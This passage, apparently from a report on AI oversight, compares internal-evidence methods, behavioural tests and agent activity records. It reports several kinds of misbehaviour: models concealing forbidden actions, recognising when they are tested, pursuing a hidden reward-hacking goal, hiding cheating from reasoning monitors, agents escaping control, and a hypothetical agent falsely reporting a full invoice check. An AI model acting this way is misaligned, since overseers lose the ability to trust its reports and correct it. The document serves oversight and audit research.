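The hint experiments may also make reasoning text look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its steps to complete a difficult task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions in such tasks.

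*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026), a study led by Chen Yueh-Han, tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.7% of cases, compared with 62% when the instruction applied to its final answer. Models that cannot easily shape their reasoning on request are less likely to disguise it well. That could change with training, so developers would need to repeat the test on each new model.

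### A 2026 model report that used internal evidence

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, shows how a developer can use evidence from inside a model. "System card" is the industry's usual name for a public model report. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, mainly because it was so good at finding software flaws.

Anthropic reported that in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions of the model had done things they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. In some of these cases, the output and written reasoning did not make clear whether the model was hiding what it had done or tidying up after a task. The company examined the model's internal activity and found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at those moments. It took this as evidence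 that the model had represented its actions as deceptive.

Internal evidence also affected how far the behavioural tests could be trusted. In about 29% of the transcripts from one set of tests, Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested, usually without writing this down. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by suppressing the internal features linked to suspicion of a test and running the test again.

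These findings changed how Anthropic interpreted particular episodes more than they changed its overall assessment. It still described the model as its best-aligned so far, with behaviour closest to what the company intended. It also thought the model probably posed a greater risk from misalignment than any earlier one, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic had restricted access because of the model's hacking skills, so the release decision did not depend on the internal evidence.

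The card also disclosed that, because of a technical error, the software that scored the model during training had access to its chain of thought in about 8% of one training stage. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Only the developer could have found the error, and readers would not have known to ask about it.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic's partners could repeat some of the behavioural tests, but checking the features requires the model's parameters, the collection of features and the original transcripts. A reviewer with all three would want to know how often the "concealment" features are active when nothing is wrong. Suppose they are active in nine out of ten cases of concealment and in 1% of harmless interactions. In a million interactions that include ten cases of concealment, they would correctly flag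 nine and wrongly flag about 10,000. The features would then be useful for examining an episode that already looked suspicious, but would be weak evidence by themselves.

Anthropic has released software for drawing attribution graphs on small public models, so other researchers can study the method, but they cannot use it to confirm the company's findings about a model they do not have.

### Internal evidence, behavioural tests or both

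Behavioural tests have clear advantages for a supervisor. They measure what a model does, which is usually what the law regulates, and another team can repeat them. They also do not require agreement on how to label a model's internal features. The Commission reached its provisional findings on TikTok without needing the exact algorithm, and an authority could similarly show that a language model gives dangerous advice by prompting it for such advice.

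Testing covers only the situations that someone thought to try. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore pass tests that resemble its training and behave differently in an unfamiliar setting. This strengthens the case for trying to understand what training has changed inside the model. But the statement comes from a team that works on interpretability, and it does not show that current tools can predict when a model will stop behaving well.

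The best evidence for inspecting a model's internals comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers by exploiting that system's biases, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams that did not know the goal tried to find it. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

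The result comes from four teams and one model, so it is suggestive at most. It also does not isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. It does support giving investigators more access than a chat window provides. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for such access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with the parameters can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities, and check an explanation by changing the model's internal activity. Developers object that each additional person with this access increases the risk of theft. They can reduce that risk by having auditors work on the company's computers, where the auditors can run tests but not copy the model.

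For the most advanced models, the EU code generally expects independent evaluators to take part before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, developers must give suitable outsiders free access to the most capable version of the model, to a version with the fewest safety restrictions and to its chains of thought. Evaluators would then not have to rely on a summary. The code does not guarantee them access to the model's parameters.

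An authority could use both kinds of evidence, finding a problem with behavioural tests and then asking for internal evidence about its cause. If a developer relied on an attribution graph to argue that a failure was harmless, the authority could choose several similar failures itself and ask for graphs of those too. It should also ask how many attempts produced nothing useful, because the method succeeds in only about a quarter of cases and a report containing only clear graphs would leave out the failed attempts.

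### What activity records add for AI agents

Supervisors can also use an AI agent's activity record, which lists the agent's instructions, each tool it used and the result, any messages to other agents and any approval by a person. The draft logging standards for high-risk systems would require some of these details.

Suppose a company asks an agent to check 400 invoices. The agent reports that it checked them all and found no errors, but the activity record shows that it opened only 60. This proves the report false, regardless of what happened inside the model. The chain of thought may show why the agent stopped at 60. For example, it may contain a sentence in which the agent decides to check a sample and assume the rest are fine. An examiner might not have looked for that sentence without the activity record, and she would need it to know whether the agent took a shortcut or ran into a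 technical fault.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, an OpenAI study, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one AI model to look for cheating by another in programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs, and 60% when it had only the actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave this out of its reasoning and often continued to cheat. A supervisor who relies on reasoning text should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning during training. Cheating is harder to hide in the record of actions, because the model has to act in order to cheat.

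If 500 agents each take 2,000 actions a day, they produce a million entries daily, and people can read only a tiny fraction of them. Nonprofit testing groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, according to Johnson. When an AI system does the monitoring, the supervisor also needs to know how often it misses something. The developer can measure this by planting known cases.

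Records held by others can provide a check on the developer. In the RubyGems case, independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. Euractiv reported that OpenAI described the agents' tasks as harmless and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Complete records from both sides should make it possible to settle such a disagreement, since neither side can alter the other's records.

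Developers still largely decide which incidents outsiders can examine. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and publish the results in August 2026. Xinhua reported that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.
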